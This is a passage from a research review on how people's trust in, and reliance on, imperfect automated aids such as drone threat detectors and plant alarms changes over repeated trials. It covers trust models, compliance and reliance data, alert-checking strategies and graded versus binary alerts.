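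Guo and Yang built the model to reproduce three patterns from earlier research: each rating depends on the one before, failures usually matter more than successes, and trust levels off. The model therefore assumes that trust levels off, and the evidence for this is how well the model fits real ratings, such as those from the 2017 drone experiment.

In this model, failures can change trust more than successes do, even when a person gives both equal weight. The loss from a failure is α / β times the gain from a success, because trust that is already high has more room to fall than to rise. When trust is 0.75, this ratio is 3. Final trust in the memory experiment averaged about 71 over the three groups, so even a person who weighted both equally would have reacted more than twice as strongly to failures. At least part of the imbalance could therefore come from this arithmetic, without any bias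 against machines that make mistakes.

In *TIP*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) extended the model to operators who also hear about an aid from a colleague. Thirty people worked in pairs through 15 sessions, searching ten locations for threats in each. In every session, the two partners were randomly assigned to different drones, one 90% reliable and the other 60%. Participants told each other how much they trusted the drone they had just used. In the extended model, a colleague's higher rating adds to α and a lower one adds to β, in proportion to the gap between the two ratings and to the listener's trust in the colleague. The researchers proved that trust in this model still converges. The model's typical error was 5.7 points for the better drone and 8.2 for the worse one, but it fitted some participants poorly because their ratings kept swinging up and down.

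### Three types of trust dynamics

In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang used the Beta model to look for such differences among 130 people. Each participant did 100 trials of the drone task with a detector that was 62%, 64%, 66%, 68% or 70% reliable, and saw after each trial whether the detector had been right. The detector always caught 80% of threats and raised a false alarm in 40% of harmless trials. The researchers varied its reliability by changing how many trials contained a threat, from 10% to 50%. As a result, its positive predictive value (PPV) ranged much more widely than its reliability, from 0.18 to 0.67.

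For each person, the researchers calculated the average logarithm of the trust ratings, which makes people with ratings near zero stand out, and the model's typical error in predicting those ratings. A standard clustering method then sorted people with similar values into groups. It found the same three types that Guo and Yang had described:

| Type | People | Share | Prediction error (points) | Trials followed blindly | Trials cross-checked |
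|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 70% | 5.7 | 42% | 51% |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 19% | 6.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 11% | 24.3 | 40% | 54% |

All three types appeared at every level of reliability, and their shares did not differ significantly between levels. With about 26 people per level, the comparison could have detected only large differences.

Among disbelievers, the average fitted weight was 6.48 for a failure and 0.43 for a success, so one failure counted about as much as 15 successes. Bayesian decision makers gave successes slightly more weight than failures (2.21 compared with 1.88). Their trust would still fall more after a failure than it rose after a success, because most of their accumulated experience was positive.

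The disbelievers scored 562 out of 1,000 for flying, compared with 695 for the Bayesian decision makers, because they spent more time looking at photographs. Their threat detection score was not significantly better, perhaps because checking made their reports more accurate but slower. The oscillators' stated trust swung widely, but they followed the detector about as often as the Bayesian decision makers and had almost the same total score.

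### Traits that predict the type

Before the experiment, participants filled in questionnaires covering 28 traits and attitudes, seven of which differed between the types. Disbelievers expected less benefit from automation and were less likely to believe that automated aids perform almost perfectly. They also tended to be more neurotic. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, positive mood, intellect (wide interests and a lively imagination) and "masculinity", which on this scale means support for distinct gender roles. Participants' general tendency to trust machines did not differ significantly between the types.

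These links are tentative. With 28 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, one or two would probably appear by chance, and none of the seven would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The oscillators' profile is based on 14 people.

Chung and Yang also built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the seven traits, to predict a person's type in advance. It was right 70% of the time, no more often than if it had called everyone a Bayesian decision maker, since 70% of the participants were. But the tree could pick out the less common types, identifying 88% of disbelievers and all the oscillators. These figures may be too high. The researchers set aside a fifth of the participants, about 26 people, to test the tree, but no number of correct answers out of 26 gives exactly 70.0%. Getting 91 right out of 130 does, which suggests that the results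 may include people whose data was used to build the tree.

### What a group average can hide

The three types describe how high a person's trust ratings are and how well the model predicts them. They don't show whether trust rose or fell, so trust can rise in one Bayesian decision maker and fall in another.

Averaging across people can hide changes in their trust. For the two people in the earlier illustration who used the 80% reliable aid, average trust is 0.65 at the start and 0.67 after 100 trials, even though one person's trust has risen by 15 points and the other's has fallen by 12. The average also hides that both people are approaching the same level.

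The mix of types can also distort comparisons between small groups. In Chung and Yang's experiment, a typical rating was about 0.57 for a Bayesian decision maker and 0.12 for a disbeliever. In a group of 13 people, replacing one Bayesian decision maker with a disbeliever would lower average trust by three or four points on a 100-point scale. Three extra disbelievers in one group could therefore be mistaken for an effect of that group's display. Plotting each person's curve helps prevent this mistake, as does comparing each person's late ratings with their early ones.

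### Familiarity slows the changes

Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, tested directly whether the same success or failure changes trust less when the user is more experienced. Their 21 participants played inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. They decided whether to pass or examine each glass without seeing it, using only the aid's warning light. After each decision, they saw whether the glass was faulty and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Everyone used four aids for 30 trials each. The first was always right, and the other three, presented in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

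Trust in each of the three imperfect aids began at about 0.6 on a rescaled range from 0 to 1. It levelled off after 20 to 25 trials with the 90% and 80% aids and after about 26 with the 70% aid. Trust fell with the 70% aid but not with the 80% aid, which is consistent with the break-even point of 72% to 76% in the memory experiment. However, starting with a perfect aid may have made people less tolerant of the imperfect ones. Each aid was used for only 30 trials, so the experiment gives little indication of whether trust stayed level.

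Failures lowered trust less and less as people gained experience with an aid. The effect of successes seemed to grow over the first nine trials, peak between trials 10 and 18, and then shrink, though only the later decline was statistically significant. Yu and colleagues call this growing resistance to change the "inertia" of trust. This inertia helps explain why average trust levels off while an aid keeps making errors, and it could make users slow to notice that a familiar aid has deteriorated.

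In runs of three failures, the third lowered trust more than either of the first two. One failure lowered trust by 0.17, two in a row by 0.32 in total and three in a row by 0.58. The Beta model predicts that each successive failure lowers trust by less. For a person with α = 5 and β = 5 and a failure weight of 2, three failures in a row would lower trust by about eight, six and four points. Perhaps people take a run of failures as a sign that the aid has broken down, which a model that only counts failures cannot represent. Runs of three were rare, though, so the figure of 0.58 is uncertain.

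As trust in the 70% aid fell, participants followed its advice less often, which made their decisions worse. With no other information about the glass, a person who always followed the light would be right 70% of the time, and one who did the opposite on a tenth of the trials would be right 66% of the time. It is reasonable to lose some trust in an aid that errs so often, but following it less helps only when the operator has better information.

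Evidence on beliefs about accuracy suggests that learning may look gradual partly because of averaging. *The Belief Update Gate* reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did ten trials of each of three tasks with AI advice, for a total of 7,200 trials. After learning whether the AI had been right, they estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of trials. People changed their estimates in 36% to 37% of the first three trials of a task and in about 29% to 33% of later ones, so experience seems to reduce how often people revise their views as well as by how much.

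On average, people revised their estimates by about half as much as a formal calculation from the evidence implied. Among only the estimates that changed, the average revision was 95% of the calculated amount. A smooth average curve can therefore result from a few people making large revisions while many make none. Some people who left their estimates unchanged may still have shifted their beliefs slightly, because people round their answers or don't bother to move a slider by one or two points.

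### When operators don't learn whether the aid was right

In all these experiments, participants received feedback on the aid's performance as they went along, but many operators do not. For example, a baggage screener who lets a suitcase through will rarely find out whether it contained a knife.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, studied the effect of feedback. Eighty students judged whether products were faulty from the length of bars on a screen. One aid had a PPV and a negative predictive value (NPV) of 0.90, and the other had 0.70 for both. Working alone, participants had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.79, compared with 2.6 for the better aid and 1.05 for the worse one. Each participant practised with one of the aids for 80 trials and received feedback after each trial. Only half of the participants continued to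 receive feedback in the next 200 trials.

| | Better aid, feedback | Better aid, no feedback | Worse aid, feedback | Worse aid, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Compliance | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sensitivity with the aid (d′) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

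Compliance here measures how far the aid's alerts shifted a participant's own threshold for calling a product faulty, and reliance measures the same for non-alerts. Feedback increased both and made people more confident in their decisions. It had no significant effect on trust ratings, although the paper's abstract mentions an increase, so people can evidently learn to use an aid more without reporting that they trust it more. Feedback also improved performance with the better aid.

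The average trust rating for the better aid was 3.35 after practice and 3.33 after 200 more trials. For the worse aid, it fell from 2.53 to 2.25. A five-point scale could miss small gains, but trust clearly did not grow steadily with extended use of a 90% reliable aid. Everyone had received feedback during practice, so the experiment can't show how trust would develop in people who never received any.

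Wiczorek and Meyer also tested the theory that people use an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Participants' confidence after working alone did not predict how much they later used the aid. Trust after practice predicted reliance only moderately (a correlation of 0.31) and did not predict compliance. People trusted the worse aid less than they trusted themselves, but still let it influence them and performed worse than they had alone. The researchers suggest that participants saw the work as a team effort to which both partners should contribute.

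Without feedback, an operator might judge an aid by how often it agrees with her. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) formalises this idea for decisions with two options. If the operator is right with probability p and the aid with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

An operator who is right 70% of the time would agree with an 80% reliable aid in 62% of cases and with a 60% reliable aid in 54%. Agreement differs by only eight points while reliability differs by 20, so she would need many more cases to tell the aids apart by agreement than by their actual accuracy. An operator who was guessing would agree with both aids half the time and could not tell them apart this way.

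Judging the aid by agreement can even turn a rise in trust into a fall. Suppose this operator counts every agreement as a success and every disagreement as a failure, with weights of 1 and 2 as before. Her trust in the 80% reliable aid would then approach 0.45 instead of 0.67. If it started at 0.50, it would fall rather than rise, because she would blame the aid for many of her own mistakes.

In experiments with conversational AI, people's willingness to follow advice tended to start high and to fall only when they saw evidence of errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, 123 students received feedback after each question; in another, 128 students received none. Across the paper's four experiments,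 people with feedback adopted the advice of a consistently correct assistant 67% of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no better at resisting the consistently wrong assistant than the consistently correct one.

An assistant that gives reasons for its answers may be harder to resist than a warning light, and five questions are too few to establish a long-term trend. But the experiment with feedback shows that people's behaviour can differ greatly from the trust they report. After the last question, students rated the consistently wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the correct one. Yet 61% of them had accepted its answer to that question, which they had felt unsure about, even though they had just seen it give four wrong answers in a row.

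## Trust and reliance over 100 trials with a frequently wrong detector

In two experiments at the University of Michigan, participants completed 100 trials of the drone surveillance task described earlier, using a binary detector that was often wrong. In both, they increasingly accepted the detector's silences without checking. Only one experiment reported trust, and the average rating hardly changed.

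### Following an 80% reliable detector

Schuler and Yang (2023), in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 students a detector that made 21 hits, 9 false alarms, 11 misses and 59 correct rejections. Its PPV was therefore 0.70 and its NPV 0.84. Participants did not know these figures in advance, but they received feedback on their performance after every trial. The researchers divided the session into quarters:

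| Trials | Blind compliance | Blind reliance | Time on flying display | Flying score (out of 250) | Search score (out of 125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 89% | 156 | 102 |
| 26–50 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 92% | 182 | 99 |
| 51–75 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 94% | 200 | 100 |
| 76–100 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 94% | 202 | 99 |

Almost all of the increase in compliance and reliance came before the last quarter of the trials. Participants made many fewer checks, which did little harm to their search scores, partly because a quick report scored more points than a slow one. They used the time they saved for flying, and their flying scores improved, although some of that improvement must have come from practice with the joystick.

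Schuler and Yang did not report trust. Their participants' tendency to follow the detector grew for about 75 trials and then levelled off, but trust may not have changed in the same way. The second experiment measured both trust and behaviour, and they changed differently over time.

### Trust in five less reliable detectors

For his 2024 dissertation, Schuler randomly assigned 125 students to five groups of 25. Each student did 100 trials and rated trust on a slider after every one. The detectors were like those in Chung and Yang's experiment on types of trust dynamics: all had the same hit rate (80%) and false alarm rate (40%), and only the number of threats differed, from 10 in the first group to 50 in the last. The two experiments may therefore share many participants. The table gives average trust as a fraction of the full scale:

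| Reliability | PPV | NPV | Trials 1–25 | Trials 26–50 | Trials 51–75 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 64% | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 66% | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 68% | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Schuler found no overall effect of quarter on trust (p = 0.93). Averaged over the five groups, trust was 0.55 in the first quarter and 0.53 in the last. The test for an overall effect only detects changes in this average. Trust rose by 0.06 in the most reliable group and fell by 0.08 in both the 64% and 66% groups, and these changes largely cancel out in the average.

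Researchers look for opposite trends by testing for an interaction, which here would mean that trust changed differently over time in different groups. Schuler reports an interaction for compliance but gives no such result for trust. The degrees of freedom he prints suggest that the trust analysis included the interaction. He followed up only significant interactions and reports no follow-up for trust, so this one probably wasn't significant.

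That would be weak evidence against opposite trends, because the same degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated each person's four averages as if they came from four different people. On that basis, the rise of 0.06 in the most reliable group has a standard error of about 0.05, so it isn't significant. Comparing each person's late ratings with their early ones would be more sensitive. If the two were correlated at 0.6, for example, the standard error would fall to about 0.03.

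The opposite trends are therefore plausible but unproven, though the groups' ranking by trust gives them some support. In the first quarter, trust had little to do with the detector's quality. The 66% group trusted its detector most, and the 64% and 70% groups gave the same average rating. By the last quarter, groups whose detectors had higher reliability and PPV generally trusted them more, as we would expect if people were learning.

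Ratings also became more varied within every group. The standard deviation grew from 0.21 to 0.33 in the 64% group and from 0.16 to 0.26 in the 68% group. The average in the 68% group barely changed, so some people's trust must have risen while other people's fell, as Schuler suspected.

Dividing the session into quarters has its own drawback, because it can hide early changes in trust. Several earlier experiments suggest that trust changes fastest in the first ten trials. If so, averaging over the first 25 conceals much of the change.

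The dissertation's statistics also contain some errors. Its table labels standard deviations as standard errors. A later table, covering nearly the same people in the 70% group, gives standard errors about a fifth as large, as expected for 25 people. Schuler reports that trust was higher for more reliable detectors (p = 0.01), but the test result he prints, F(1, 492) = 3.29, corresponds to p = 0.07. Treating the five groups as separate categories would give about 0.01, so he may have misprinted the degrees of freedom.

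### Following the detector more without trusting it more

Behaviour changed more than trust did. This table compares the first quarter with the last:

| PPV | Trust | Blind compliance | Blind reliance | Alerts ignored without checking | Alerts checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.48 to 0.48 | 0.26 to 0.06 | 0.47 to 0.66 | 0.08 to 0.36 | 0.66 to 0.59 |
| 0.33 | 0.55 to 0.47 | 0.32 to 0.18 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.05 to 0.28 | 0.63 to 0.54 |
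| 0.46 | 0.60 to 0.52 | 0.15 to 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.85 to 0.65 |
| 0.57 | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.30 to 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.65 to 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 0.55 to 0.61 | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.29 to 0.40 | 0.02 to 0.02 | 0.65 to 0.44 |

Blind reliance rose in every group. Blind compliance rose in three groups but fell in the two with the lowest PPV, where participants increasingly ignored alerts without looking at the photographs (the cry wolf effect).

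A single trust rating can't represent both kinds of change. With a PPV of 0.18 and an NPV of 0.96, a sensible person would consider the alerts nearly worthless and the silences very reliable. She might rate her trust at 0.48 throughout the session while learning to ignore the alerts and accept the silences. Schuler lists the single rating as a limitation.

This explanation doesn't work for the group with a PPV of 0.46, whose trust fell by 0.08 while both blind compliance and blind reliance nearly doubled. A better explanation is that participants expected to score more by following the detector than by checking, even if they didn't trust it more. They may also have become tired of checking, or noticed that flying was worth twice as many points as the search. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

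The same group also checked alerts far more often than the others from the start. Schuler suggests that a PPV close to one half left this group's members unsure what to do. But they checked 85% of alerts in the first quarter, when they had little experience of the detector, and the group with a PPV of 0.57, which is about as ambiguous, checked only 65%. Each group had only 25 people, so this one may have included more habitual checkers by chance.

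### When checking pays

Whether people followed the detector too much or too little depends on what a check costs. Schuler's rule compares the points that an operator can expect from each possible response to an alert. Suppose that a correct search decision earns V points and a wrong one earns nothing, and that looking at the photographs always reveals the truth but costs C points in flying. If the PPV is p, the expected points are:

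- p × V for reporting a threat without looking,
- (1 − p) × V for ignoring the alert without looking,
- V − C for looking first.

Looking is better than reporting when p is below 1 − C / V, and better than ignoring when p is above C / V. It is therefore the best choice only when

C / V < p < 1 − C / V.

If V is 5 and C is 1, checking is worthwhile at any PPV between 0.2 and 0.8. The range narrows as C grows and disappears once C reaches half of V.

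To estimate C, Schuler compared the average flying score on trials with and without a check, using all 12,500 trials. The difference was 3.97 points. Checking would be worthwhile only if the PPV were both above 0.79 and below 0.21, which is impossible. The best response was therefore to report every alert in groups with a PPV above 0.5 and ignore every alert in groups with a PPV below 0.5.

| PPV | Points for reporting | Points for ignoring | Points for looking first |
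|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.91 | 4.09 | 1.03 |
| 0.33 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.03 |
| 0.46 | 2.31 | 2.69 | 1.03 |
| 0.57 | 2.86 | 2.14 | 1.03 |
| 0.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.03 |

These figures leave out the points participants lost for slow reports, but including them would not change the best response in any group. By the same reasoning, participants should have accepted all silences, since every NPV was at least 0.75.

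In the three groups with a PPV below 0.5, a participant who ignored every alert and accepted every silence would never report a threat. They would be right in 90, 80 or 70 of the 100 trials, compared with 62, 64 or 66 for someone who always followed the detector. No real surveillance unit would accept such a policy, and it beats following the detector here only because participants lose no more than five points for missing a threat.

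If a missed threat loses participants an extra M points, the lower limit in Schuler's general rule becomes C / (V + M). With M = 100, it would fall to 0.04, and checking would be the best response to alerts with a PPV of 0.18. At the higher PPVs, participants should report every alert immediately, because false alarms would still lose them so few points.

The figure of 3.97 points is also uncertain, because participants chose when to check. They checked more in the early trials, when they were still learning to fly, and average flying scores rose by about 1.8 points per trial between the first quarter and the last. Frequent checkers may also have already been weaker pilots. Some of the 3.97 points may therefore reflect practice and skill rather than checking itself. If checking actually lowered the score by two points, it would be worthwhile for PPVs between 0.4 and 0.6, and the heavy checking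 in the group with a PPV of 0.46 would look reasonable.

### All-or-nothing strategies and probability matching

An operator who responds the same way to all or nearly all alerts is using an extreme response strategy. Schuler set the threshold at 90% of alerts. An operator who uses probability matching follows alerts about as often as they are correct. For example, someone who knows that 70% of alerts are true might report a threat after 70% of them and ignore the rest.

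Matching sounds reasonable but wastes points. If the operator can't tell good alerts from bad ones, the share of correct decisions is

p × p + (1 − p) × (1 − p),

or 0.58 when p is 0.70. Following every alert would give 0.70. Over the 30 alerts in Schuler and Yang's experiment, matching would produce about 17 correct decisions and following every alert would produce 21.

By the last quarter of that experiment, 31 of the 41 participants blindly followed either more than 90% of alerts or fewer than 10%. Few individuals behaved like the average, which seemed to move towards matching. Average blind compliance rose from 0.29 to 0.54, closer to the PPV of 0.70, and average blind reliance rose from 0.44 to 0.65, closer to the NPV of 0.84. The standard deviation of compliance grew from 0.36 to 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.50 that is possible with an average of 0.54.

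Schuler and Yang's table lists 16 of these people at the high end and 15 at the low end, but their text reverses these numbers. At the start, four were at the high end and 19 at the low end. For silences, the number at the high end rose from eight to 20.

The low end, which the paper calls "extreme disuse", also includes people who checked every alert. The 2024 experiment counted ignoring and checking separately. In its group with a PPV of 0.67, nobody ignored nearly all the alerts, while seven people were still checking nearly all of them in the last quarter. Most of the low compliers in the earlier experiment were therefore probably checkers, and we can infer little from their behaviour about whether they valued the detector.

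Participants in the 2024 experiment moved towards the best policy but mostly remained far from it:

| Strategy, all five groups together | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to nearly all alerts, by Schuler's rule | 5 of 125 | 24 of 125 |
| Checking nearly all alerts | 59 of 125 | 45 of 125 |
| Blindly accepting nearly all silences | 12 of 125 | 45 of 125 |

In the last quarter of the trials, almost twice as many people checked nearly every alert as gave the best response to nearly every alert. The group with a PPV of 0.46 reported more alerts over time, although it should have ignored them. It lost only about 0.4 points for each alert it reported instead of ignoring.

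Total scores rose in every group by roughly 40 to 50 points between the first quarter and the last, mainly because participants flew better. The two groups with the lowest PPVs scored highest, averaging 282 and 278 points per quarter, compared with 253 to 258 in the others. Schuler connects this partly to their better strategies, but he also notes that correctly doing nothing earned five points without a time deduction. This advantage was large enough that someone in the 62% group who never reported a threat would have earned 112.5 search points per quarter, about the same as the group's actual average of 112 in the last quarter.

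Extreme strategies were much rarer in the first experiments to look for them. Schuler describes an experiment by Bliss and colleagues (1995) in which just under 10% of participants used an extreme strategy, mostly following alarms that were 75% reliable and ignoring those that were 25% reliable. In a later comparison of seven studies, Bliss found that people were much more likely to respond to every alarm when they couldn't verify the alarms. Schuler argues that counting strategies over a whole session can hide extreme ones, because someone who follows every alert at first and ignores every alert later appears to use a mixed strategy. Counting by quarter avoids this, but each quarter contains only about a dozen alerts, so a few similar responses in a row can look like a fixed strategy.

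The participants were students with no experience of the job, and operators who know their work may behave differently. Schuler cites two experiments by Sanchez and colleagues (2014) that used an agricultural vehicle simulator. Over 240 events of 15 seconds each, participants steered while an aid that was 95.4% reliable warned them of collisions. They adjusted how often they checked in ways that improved their joint performance with the aid. However, people with experience in the field were less inclined to follow the aid, especially when they could do the task by hand.

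A single session may also be too short for behaviour to settle. In the last quarter of the 2024 experiment, blind compliance was still rising in the groups with PPVs of 0.57 and 0.67. Schuler describes a warehouse simulation by Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) that lasted two or four days, in which compliance and reliance increased over time.

### False alarms and misses

Schuler's five groups can't show whether false alarms or misses do more harm, because the detectors with the most false alarms also had the fewest misses. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) separated the two kinds of error. This technical report describes the experiment with two 60% reliable aids mentioned earlier, which was also published as an article in 2007.

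Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to report when its value left a safe range, which happened in half the trials. Each student did 20 practice trials and 80 experimental trials of 30 seconds. One group worked without an aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the fourth group's gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

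| | No aid | Perfect aid | Only false alarms | Only misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | – | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| NPV | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Sensitivity of the person's gauge decisions (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The aid whose only errors were false alarms made participants worse at detecting gauge failures than they would have been alone. The aid whose only errors were misses caused a smaller, non-significant drop. Participants in the false alarm group agreed with 35% of the false alerts.

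More surprisingly, before any alert or failure, people with this aid tracked clearly worse than people with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge while the aid was silent. The aid was always right when it was silent, so they could have ignored the gauge at those times if false alarms affected only compliance. Dixon and colleagues took the worse tracking as a loss of reliance.

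Distrust is only one possible reason. This aid gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and 12 seconds after the start. People who expected an alert in nine trials out of ten had good reason to start reading the gauge early, even if they trusted the aid when it stayed silent. The groups also had only about eight people each, and the difference in tracking between the false alarm and miss groups was not significant.

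False alarms may also do more damage because people notice them more. An alarm followed by nothing is obvious, while an operator may never discover a miss. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two kinds of error equally noticeable in a drone collision task with 68 participants. Trust fell by similar amounts with both kinds, but compliance was higher with the aid that tended to miss threats, and reliance was higher with the aid that tended to give false alarms. False alarms could still have lowered reliance a little, as long as misses lowered it more.

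Misses had the stronger effect in a chemical plant simulation by Gérard and Manzey (2010), which Schuler reviews. Lowering PPV from 0.90 to 0.70 reduced blind compliance by about a quarter, while lowering NPV only from 0.98 to 0.93 reduced blind reliance by as much. Gérard and Manzey thought people particularly wanted to avoid overlooking a fault. Overall, the evidence supports Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, but it doesn't show that one kind of error is always worse.

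### The 70% estimate

Human factors researchers often say that an aid must be about 70% reliable to be worth using. The figure comes from a review by Wickens and Dixon (2007), who pooled 35 results from 20 studies that compared people's performance with and without a diagnostic aid. Performance improved with the aid's reliability. Based on the fitted line, people on average did worse with the aid than without it when its reliability was below 0.70, and better when it was above.

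Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that operators depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but may still depend on one below about 75% reliability even when they would do better to ignore it. In Schuler's pooled data, people were more likely to check than to follow blindly when the PPV was below about 0.70 or the NPV below about 0.60. He considers this appropriate given the 70% estimate, although that estimate is for overall reliability and his figures are for alerts and silences separately.

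In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), 36 people made easy and difficult judgements with a good aid, a poor aid or no aid. The poor aid did not improve accuracy, which is consistent with the estimate. The good aid helped only with the difficult judgements, so even a highly reliable aid does not always help.

The estimate may also depend on what researchers measure. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite driving simulator studies in which warnings shortened braking times even though more than 20% were false. They also describe an experiment in which a visual cue helped drivers locate hazards faster even though it was right only half the time. But accuracy dropped sharply when the cue pointed to the wrong place, so whether the cue was useful depends on how much speed matters relative to accuracy.

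Reliability explained 41% of the variation in Wickens and Dixon's data, so many exceptions are possible. Schuler's 2024 experiment can't test the estimate directly because it had no group without an aid, but its least reliable detector shows how an exception could arise. That detector was right in 62% of trials, and under the experiment's scoring, participants would have scored higher by never reporting anything. The same detector would be valuable if missing a threat were disastrous and checking were easy. An operator who looked at the photographs only after an alert would inspect 44 sets instead of 100 and still find eight of the ten threats.

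## Graded alerts compared with binary alerts

Researchers have compared likelihood alerts with binary ones since 1988, mostly to find out whether likelihood alerts lead to better decisions. Few asked participants how much they trusted the alerts. Apart from the 2017 drone experiment, only one of the comparisons below measured trust more than once with the same alerts. Its participants trusted likelihood alerts more than binary ones, but their trust did not grow with use.

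In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) gave people a main tracking task, which was easy or hard, and a second task of deciding whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system advised them using either two states or four, with two grades of alert and two of non-alert. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, likelihood alerts improved the signal decisions only when tracking was hard, and did not affect tracking. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such alerts can help people divide their attention and need not add to their load. Only four people took part, so the averages depend heavily on the individuals. The conclusions cover performance and attention, not trust.

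### Trust before and after 100 containers

An experiment that Wiczorek and Manzey published in 2014 provides the fullest data on trust. Wiczorek and colleagues used the same simulated chemical plant in their experiment on the number of alert levels.

Sixty people took part, about 15 in each of four conditions. They calculated chemical orders while a detector judged a new container every eight seconds. The alerts were the same as those described earlier. Per 100 containers, the binary version gave 68 red alarms, and the three-state likelihood version gave 16 red alarms and 52 amber warnings. Half of the participants could only repair a container or leave it alone. The other half could first open a picture of the container, which had 16 green marks if it was faulty and 15 if it was sound. Checking took time but always showed whether the container was faulty.

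Participants first practised on 60 containers, hearing a sound after each wrong decision, and then rated their trust in the whole system. They judged another 100 containers without feedback, which took about 15 minutes, and rated their trust again.

People trusted the likelihood alerts more than the binary ones (p = 0.003), and trusted both kinds more when they could check. Trust did not change overall between the two ratings. Among people who couldn't check, it stayed level with both kinds of alert, but this is weak evidence that trust stabilises with experience. They also got no feedback, so they had learned almost nothing new about the detector since practice. Any rapid early change would also have ended before the first rating.

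People who could check went on learning, and their trust did change. It rose slightly with binary alerts and fell with likelihood alerts. Wiczorek and Manzey had not expected this, and the statistical support is thin (p = 0.045, for one of seven effects in the analysis). Their explanation starts from what people chose to check:

| | Binary alarms | Likelihood: red alarms | Likelihood: amber warnings |
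|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 43% | 88% | 29% |
| Acted on, when checking was impossible | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Checked, when checking was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |
| Acted on blindly, when checking was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |

These percentages mean that people with binary alerts checked about 63 alerts and found 43% of them correct, while people with likelihood alerts checked about 48 warnings and six alarms and found 35% correct. The detector was equally accurate for both groups, but the second group mostly checked its less accurate alerts. If that is why their trust fell, a display can lower people's trust in an aid by directing them to its errors, even while making the aid more useful to them. Wiczorek and Manzey also suggest that trust may lose its meaning when people can remove all uncertainty by checking.

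People completed more chemical orders with likelihood alerts than with binary alerts, whether or not they could check (p = 0.011). They also made fewer wrong decisions about containers, but only when they couldn't check. If those who couldn't check acted equally often on true and false alerts of the same colour, the percentages imply about 36 wrong responses to alerts with the binary system and 24 with the likelihood system. They would have missed about nine faults after an alert with the binary system and ten or eleven with the likelihood system, so the whole reduction would come from fewer unnecessary repairs.

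### How many levels help

The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues with 44 students kept the binary and three-state systems and added a four-state one, which split the amber warnings into two grades. Nobody could check the containers. The researchers did not measure trust, but they counted how many alerts of each kind participants acted on:

| Alert | PPV | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow warning, four-state system | 0.18 | 1 of 34 |
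| Warning, three-state system | 0.29 | 12 of 52 |
| Alarm, binary system | 0.43 | 38 of 68 |
| Amber warning, four-state system | 0.50 | 12 of 18 |
| Red alarm, three-state and four-state systems | 0.88 | 16 of 16 |

People acted more often on alerts that were more likely to be true. They made fewer wrong decisions with three states than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly. Unlike in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, the alert format had no effect on the number of chemical orders. Wiczorek and colleagues attribute this to the binary group acting on fewer alarms this time, which left its members about as much time for the orders as everyone else had.

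The fourth level is less informative than it looks. A missed fault and an unnecessary repair each cost two points, so the best policy was to act on alerts with a PPV above 0.5 and ignore those below. An alert with a PPV of exactly 0.50 is a toss-up. The next table compares the wrong decisions that the best policy would produce with the number implied by participants' responses, again assuming that they couldn't tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour:

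| System | Wrong decisions per 100, best policy | Wrong decisions per 100, implied by responses |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 30 | 36 |
| Three-state | 18 | 23 |
| Four-state | 18 | 19 |

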